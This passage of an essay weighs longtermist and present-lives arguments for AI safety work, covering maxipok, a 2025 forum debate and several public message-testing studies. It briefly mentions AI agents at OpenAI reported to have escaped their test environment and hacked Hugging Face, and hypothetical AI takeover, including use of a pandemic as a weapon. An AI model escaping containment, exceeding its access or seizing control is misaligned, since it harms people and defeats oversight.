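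Their example is a world in which small terrorist groups can build weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse for as long as it lasted. If the future is worth 100 without the government, the lower risk adds 1 (0.01 × 100) and the lower quality subtracts 5. Under maxipok, creating the government is still the better choice.

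A cost-benefit analysis restricted to people alive today might well recommend the world government too. If a life is valued at $7 million, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of death is worth $70,000 to each citizen. A world government that achieved this cut would pass the analysis unless people would pay more than $70,000 to avoid the extra control during their own lifetimes. The centuries their descendants lived under it would count only if people alive today cared about those descendants.

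Maxipok would be a good rule if every likely future were either excellent or nearly worthless, because then the only way to help would be to make an excellent future more likely. The Forethought researchers call this assumption Dichotomy, and Bostrom relied on something like it. He suggested that many civilisations that started out good enough would drift towards the best path. The researchers compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that pass close enough and lets the rest escape.

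They doubt the pull is that strong. An immortal dictator who controlled everything might learn what is morally good and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to be changed. Without a dictator, people might still fail to work out what is good, or find that earlier decisions had limited what they could do.

One reply is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so even those with only a weak wish to do good would put most of their wealth towards it. The researchers answer that some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish of each of many people to be richer than all the others. Moral wants can also be mistaken, and a wealthy civilisation could devote its galaxies to "endless temples to their favoured god".

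Another defence of Dichotomy supposes that value has a ceiling. If a hundred billion happy people lived in freedom on a restored Earth, with little suffering among animals, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. Perhaps such a world is already close to as good as possible, in which case most surviving futures might also be near the ceiling. A third defence holds that the best uses of resources are so much better than the others that the others count for almost nothing. The researchers consider all three defences inadequate.

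They add two general objections. First, different groups may divide the future's resources, and if one part goes well and another goes poorly, the future's total value would fall somewhere in the middle. Second, someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true must allow for the chance that it is false, in which case the improvements it rules out would matter a great deal.

Their argument refutes Maxipok as a universal rule but leaves open how often the two goals conflict. The 1% and 5% figures are invented, and the dispute is partly about definitions. A locked-in regime that destroyed half the future's value could count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, since the loss would be permanent and arguably drastic, and Maxipok would then tell us to prevent it. The remaining disagreement is about smaller permanent losses. These matter only if today's choices can last, and the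 researchers think they can because AGI may soon allow some people or systems to make their decisions permanent.

### The 2025 debate week

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum debated whether the next talented person or donor would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by making the futures in which we survive more valuable. Readers marked how far they agreed or disagreed on a scale. A footnote defined "our" as covering all intelligent life that began on Earth, including digital minds.

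That footnote changed the question. In a post from *Existential Choices Debate Week*, MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction, which would leave no intelligent successors. If AI systems killed every human and built their own civilisation, that would be human extinction but not total extinction. Most work on AI safety would then count as improving the futures in which "we" survive, even when its purpose is to stop AI from killing everyone. MacAskill expected few people who properly understood the statement to vote for it.

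In the comments on *Discussion Thread*, voters interpreted the statement in incompatible ways. One ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly, while another followed it and disagreed, arguing that nearly all existential risk from AI concerns the quality of a future in which some kind of intelligence survives. Several put the chance of total extinction this century at about 1% or lower, which leaves little risk for prevention work to reduce. The organisers then proposed clarifying that a world run by AI without consciousness or moral worth would count as extinction. A reader objected that people who disagree about moral worth would still disagree about which outcomes count as extinction.

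*Best of*, the organisers' wrap-up, charts the final vote. Voters had answered different questions, so their reasons are more informative than where they placed themselves.

Voters who favoured preventing extinction mostly said it is more tractable, meaning that effort is more likely to achieve something. One doubted that anyone could name a project that was started 20 years ago to improve the distant future and still matters. Another said he was wary of shaping anything beyond survival, because visions of the future that would have seemed fine a century ago would seem bad today. Voters on the other side argued that most people already want to avoid extinction, while few are planning for life after AGI. Many feared that a surviving civilisation would contain vast suffering among farmed animals or digital minds.

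One voter who saw no value in creating new people for their own sake still put improving the future ahead of preventing extinction, which complicates the link between rejecting longtermism and worrying about extinction. The voter argued that preventing extinction helps only the billions who would otherwise die, but if humanity survives, there will be an astronomical number of people whose lives could go well or badly. This voter gives full weight to how future people fare if they exist, but none to whether they exist. The person-affecting view discussed so far counts only people who already exist, so it does not support this priority. The two positions are easy to confuse because both deny that a future without people is a loss.

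jackva thought the whole exercise was a mistake. He argued that few projects predictably serve one of these goals and not the other, and that a public debate about trading extinction against other losses would put off potential allies.

### Which choices the views would change

He is right about much of the current work. Research on making AI systems do what people intend protects both people alive today and humanity's future, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation shows that it is cheap enough to pass a government's cost-benefit test. Every view also gives reason to support rules that stop one company or country from gaining sole control of AGI, since a tyranny would hurt people alive today. The views differ over some other projects.

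Refuges save too few people to pass a cost-benefit test and matter mainly for rebuilding afterwards. By contrast, Greenblatt notes that some measures might reduce deaths even though they would not stop a takeover in the long run. Protective equipment and early detection of new diseases would reduce deaths if AI systems used a pandemic as a weapon. Someone who counts only people alive today should value such protection almost as highly as preventing the takeover, if the survivors would then have tolerable lives. For a strong longtermist, it is worth little once humans have lost control of the future.

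The views differ on how much the length of a tyranny matters. If people now alive have about 40 years left, a dictatorship that lasts 40 years is as bad for them as one that lasts forever. On the impersonal view, the permanent one is incomparably worse, so it is worth accepting a somewhat higher chance of temporary oppression to avoid any chance of permanent oppression. The Forethought researchers accordingly favour measures with little present benefit. They suggest that major treaties on space and on the rights of digital beings should lapse unless governments renew them, and that countries should temporarily ban claims to resources beyond Earth. They also list delaying AGI to give people more time to deliberate, which can delay medical progress by years for people alive today.

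There is little public evidence that money and researchers have left refuges and the rights of digital minds for work such as protective equipment, as one would expect if the appeal to present lives had changed what the field does. Giving What We Can's new heading and 80,000 Hours' move towards AGI did not come with a new view of whose lives count. Longtermists' own change of research agenda is better documented. Forethought has studied how a small group could use AI to seize power and what settlements might follow AGI, reasoning that survival alone does not secure a good future.

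## Whether the new presentation persuades, and whether it is honest

If the appeal to present lives has done little to change which projects people pursue, its main use is to win people over. Alexander and Nanda expected it to persuade more people than longtermism could. MacAskill was not sure they were right, and in his 2022 reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* he also warned that people who join for the wrong reason may later do the wrong thing.

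### Promoting goals or promoting means

MacAskill's rule was to promote what you fundamentally care about, or a weaker version of it that points the same way. For a longtermist, preventing an AI catastrophe is a means to a good future. The best means can change when the world changes or when we learn more about it, and people who have heard only about the means won't know what to do next. People told to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which is bad for animals because it takes far more chickens than cows to supply the same amount of meat. MacAskill's other example was the 1970s campaign against nuclear power, which left environmentalists hating what he considers one of the best clean technologies.

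He also advised people to promote the ideas they are least likely to abandon within ten years. He was less sure of any forecast about AI than of the claim that future generations deserve more protection, though he allowed that others might feel the opposite. Another commenter pointed out that a longtermist would still rank AI among the most important problems if the chance of catastrophe in the next 30 years were only one in a thousand, whereas someone who discounts the future at 5% a year might not. The same commenter thought most arguments for a high probability were brittle, and their own estimate came from years of work in the field, so a newcomer could only take it on trust.

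Nanda replied that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so putting longtermism first only gives them one more claim to accept. He thought very few people accept those arguments and then choose another problem because they don't care about future people. He also wanted people who reject longtermism to feel welcome in the field. But he limited his claim to recruiting people for careers in AI safety. MacAskill's aim was closer to changing what society values, and Nanda doubted that a slow change in values would matter much if powerful AI arrived within 20 years.

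### MacAskill's predictions, four years later

MacAskill described three ways that promoting existential risk by itself could go wrong, one of which was that people would neglect the danger of locking in poor values. This has partly come true. The fullest work on the subject comes from Forethought, whose researchers care about the long term, as MacAskill would have expected. But one version of the worry has reached the public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that the firm tested on focus groups that summer, which included a warning that some people might use AI to gain control over others. Tyranny is much easier to explain as a threat to people alive today than a comfortable world with permanently mediocre values, which is the sort of loss that worried MacAskill.

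His second prediction was that people who don't care about future generations would learn how good AI could be for them personally, "a digital immortality of bliss", and decide the risk was worth taking. He thought this view was already common in Silicon Valley. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows that the reasoning holds under a wide range of assumptions, and some readers on LessWrong welcomed it. That makes the prediction plausible, but it doesn't show that warnings about extinction have turned anyone into an accelerationist. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept building more powerful systems after signing the extinction statement in 2023, but they were already doing so before.

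The focus groups suggest that the general public is unlikely to make this move. Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy. MacAskill's prediction is about people who find both the danger and the promise believable, and such people are probably much more common among AI engineers than among voters.

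The remaining prediction was that if AI progress slowed, recruits would drift off to do "whatever" and those who had sounded the alarm would get a bad reputation. Nobody can judge this yet, because progress sped up instead. 80,000 Hours kept its strategy when it moved its AGI forecast slightly later, but that is a weak test because its staff still had long-term aims to fall back on. A better test would come if the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 turned out to be badly wrong, since dates like that one drew many people to the cause.

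### What the message tests found

MacAskill thought it was easy to misjudge, without evidence, which ideas would appeal to people, so he cited tests by Rethink Priorities. One of the three most successful messages used the pandemic to argue for preparing for risks to "humanity's long-term future". Another was that there was an uncomfortably high chance that the listener's children or grandchildren would face some great danger, and the third was about ensuring a good future for several generations of descendants. MacAskill concluded that the public liked longtermism and existential risk about equally, and he suspected that the weaker form of longtermism did better. When the researchers asked which dangers governments should prepare for, AI came last of about ten, though he thought little could be learned from this.

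A commenter who couldn't find the data concluded instead that the results favoured risk wording, because two of the three messages emphasise danger much more than the distant future. That is a fair reading, but none of the three resembles Alexander's warning, since they don't mention AI or tell listeners that they might die.

Two years later Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies and published them as *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). In one, about 2,100 American adults saw the names of several ideas, short descriptions of them, or both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups and was the idea people most often picked as their least favourite. In another, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions on a seven-point scale. The last column of the table shows the researchers' estimate of the share of people who would rate AI safety above each of the other ideas.

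| Idea | Average rating out of 7 | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

This is the best evidence for dropping the word "longtermism". It contradicts MacAskill's impression that weak longtermism might do better than existential risk, since Americans also preferred the term "existential risk reduction". But longtermism's score of 4.75 is above the middle of the scale, so people disliked it only by comparison. The description they read also mentioned influencing a future "hundreds or thousands of years away", which is colder than MacAskill's own talk of protecting future generations. Rethink Priorities also asked the British participants which idea they would most like to learn more about, and longtermism came last again. It did not measure whether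 anyone would act on these preferences, and it warned readers not to rely heavily on pilot studies.

The ideas that did well don't mention death, so their scores aren't evidence that a warning of extinction would do well too. The remaining pilot came closer to testing such a warning. About 1,400 Americans read either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. For AI, the moderate description was about making it safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one said that AI could threaten "the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The drop was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but there was none for pandemics, even though the stronger wording mentioned the destruction of humanity. AI wasn't among the causes with a large drop or those with none.

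Existential risk scored lowest of six themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each theme. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth. This method measures how compelling each message is compared with the others, so a message can come last and still persuade. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups that want to mobilise the public, and they concluded that advocates should lead with everyday harms.

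Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score by arguing that people avoid reminders of their own death and find it hard to engage with dangers far from their own experience. If the reminder of death puts people off, "you and everyone you know might die" should make things worse, but if the distance does, it should help. A test that compares whole themes can't separate the two explanations. They add that people already in AI safety are unusual because a warning of mortal danger moved them to act, which is a good reason for Nanda and Alexander not to judge the message by its effect on themselves.

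AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll on whether arguments change people's estimates of the danger. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read an argument, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The average rose by only about 1.3%. Across the whole survey, initial estimates averaged 24%. People rated a dummy argument, about AI making music, as one of the most compelling. In an earlier round, where counterarguments appeared under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

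Views shifted more in a live audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at Harvard before and after Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who knew little about the subject, it rose by 12 points, and none lowered their estimate. Kestin raised objections on stage, but Soares could answer them, which the AI Impacts poll did not allow. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the study. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

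These studies also did not examine why people would mind a catastrophe. They show that an argument can raise someone's estimate of the danger, which both presentations need to do, but they do not show whether mentioning future people helps.

The most striking result came from dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each moment. In July 2026, Engagious told groups of conservative and liberal Americans that the heads of AI companies were themselves worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August it replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who had dismissed talk of catastrophic risk as fearmongering then found the risk plausible, and many were horrified.

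Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. Still, the AI Impacts poll also found that the argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, which may have lowered the estimates of people who would have guessed higher. Whatever the reason, neither result is encouraging for advocates who rely on lists of eminent signatories.

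Engagious also found in its first round that people supported the six policies it described, including mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. So the choice between longtermist arguments and arguments about present lives may hardly matter for winning votes on such measures. Reaching people at all may matter more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator received 1.6 million.

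None of these tests gave one group the argument from present lives and another the argument from future generations, then compared what the groups did afterward. Alexander and MacAskill were arguing about that comparison.

### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Critics often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers registered their predictions beforehand.

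The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. The closest result to a distraction effect was in the second experiment, where ratings of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

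This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger leaves readers less worried about others. Supporters of AI safety have gone further, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* presents it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, while the distraction complaint is often about governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the evidence, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible. However, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside the talk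 of extinction.

Conflicts can still arise over particular rules. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that limits on releasing AI models openly might help to keep a dangerous system under control, but could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. They also argue that legislatures can pass only a limited number of laws a year. Many members of the public who disagree with the extinction statement reason similarly. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of people agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, and the most common theme among those who disagreed was that other problems, particularly climate change, mattered more.

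### Critics who see longtermism behind the warnings

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks a change of wording should reassure nobody. In a 2022 Salon article, Torres wrote that longtermists work hard to "sell" their view to the public, and so advised readers to be very cautious about how MacAskill and his colleagues present it. Torres has argued elsewhere that the idea of existential risk already contains a vision of a vast, technologically transformed future, so anyone who adopts the term also adopts some of the ideology.

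Torres is right that the term "existential risk", as Bostrom and Ord define it, brings in the long-term future, and Alexander's looser use of it lends support to this criticism. But the objection doesn't apply to the plain claim that AI might kill people now alive. Nanda and Vanessa, who are not longtermists, make that claim, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation gives the same answer whether or not they care about the long-term future. If longtermists benefit from an argument, that is a reason to check it carefully, but the argument may still be sound.

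Other critics question whose lives the warnings put first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the global North use the existential framing in a way that amounts to "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper doesn't dismiss existential risk entirely, but it points to harms that have already begun in poorer countries, such as misinformation campaigns in Kenya. Presenting the risk as a threat to people alive today only partly answers this criticism. An AI that killed everyone would kill Kenyans too, and the argument from present lives counts them fully. But a donor who counts only the living also has to compare AI safety with malaria programmes, many of which save lives in the same countries, and that comparison is close.

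Richards and colleagues think the danger is remote, though they do not object to counting the harm to people alive today. They reason that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence would want to keep us alive. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, factories and power stations were all automated, and they think the route to such an economy is long, with many "natural checkpoints" where people could step in. They compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero outweighs every other problem.

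The comparison works best against arguments that rest on the size of the future. For someone who counts only the people now alive, a finite number, the dispute comes down to the probability, as Alexander and Nanda wanted. Richards and colleagues are right that the physical economy is still far from running itself. Their checkpoints are less reassuring, because they assume people will notice each one in time and still be able to act. The escape of agents at OpenAI in July 2026 is a small warning that a company may learn only afterwards what its systems have done.

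The essay's proposals are milder than its title. It supports continuing some research on extinction risk and only denies that the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responds to a similar editorial in *Nature* by asking why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term dangers, and about the connections between them.

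### Which reason a recruit should hear

Lifland's objection to Alexander was partly about honesty. He thought AI risk was not clearly the top priority if only people alive today counted, so it seemed to him somewhat dishonest to tell recruits that it was. He was most concerned about people who would work on the problem themselves, since they have to make many decisions on their own and need coherent reasons for them. He was less sure that the same standard applied to donors, and even less sure about policymakers. Much of his objection would disappear if the speaker added that extinction would be worse than the deaths alone.

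Alexander had asked philosophers to be this open about their motives. With everyone else, he saw no need to start with a disputed theory if the listener already had enough reason to care. As a compromise, Todd suggested opening with the danger, because it is the most important fact, and bringing in the long term a few steps later. One commenter on Alexander's post, who often talked to newcomers, found that they took longtermism more seriously than the idea that AI might kill them personally, and recommended being open about both.

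Offering people a second sound reason is not dishonest. A doctor who recommends a flu jab for your own sake needn't mention that she also wants to protect your neighbours, as long as the reason she gives is true and strong enough to support what she asks of you. Saving people alive today is reason enough for a voter to support $10 billion of AI safety research, whatever the campaigners' private motives, but it may not be reason enough for a donor to give to AI safety instead of malaria nets. A campaigner who favours AI safety because of the value of future generations, but tells the donor only about the living, leaves out the part of the argument that decides the question.

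Most of the people in this history meet this standard. Nanda left out longtermism because he didn't rely on it. Townsend's group explained that its new heading was meant for donors with either motive. Zabel's memo is a harder case, since she was advising longtermists to talk less about longtermism. But she had come to believe that the danger was near enough to justify the work without it, and she published the advice. Rethink Priorities said in a footnote to its 2024 pilots that advocates should not use message tests to "disguise their true beliefs".

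The presentation is harder to keep honest when the listener replies. Suppose a longtermist warns someone that AI might kill him, and he answers that it might also cure ageing, so on balance he would like it soon. If she then objects that haste would endanger future generations, she may be right, but she is now counting lives she left out at first. She should either have mentioned those generations at the start or be ready to argue for delay on his terms, by showing that a few more years of safety work would improve his own chances of survival.
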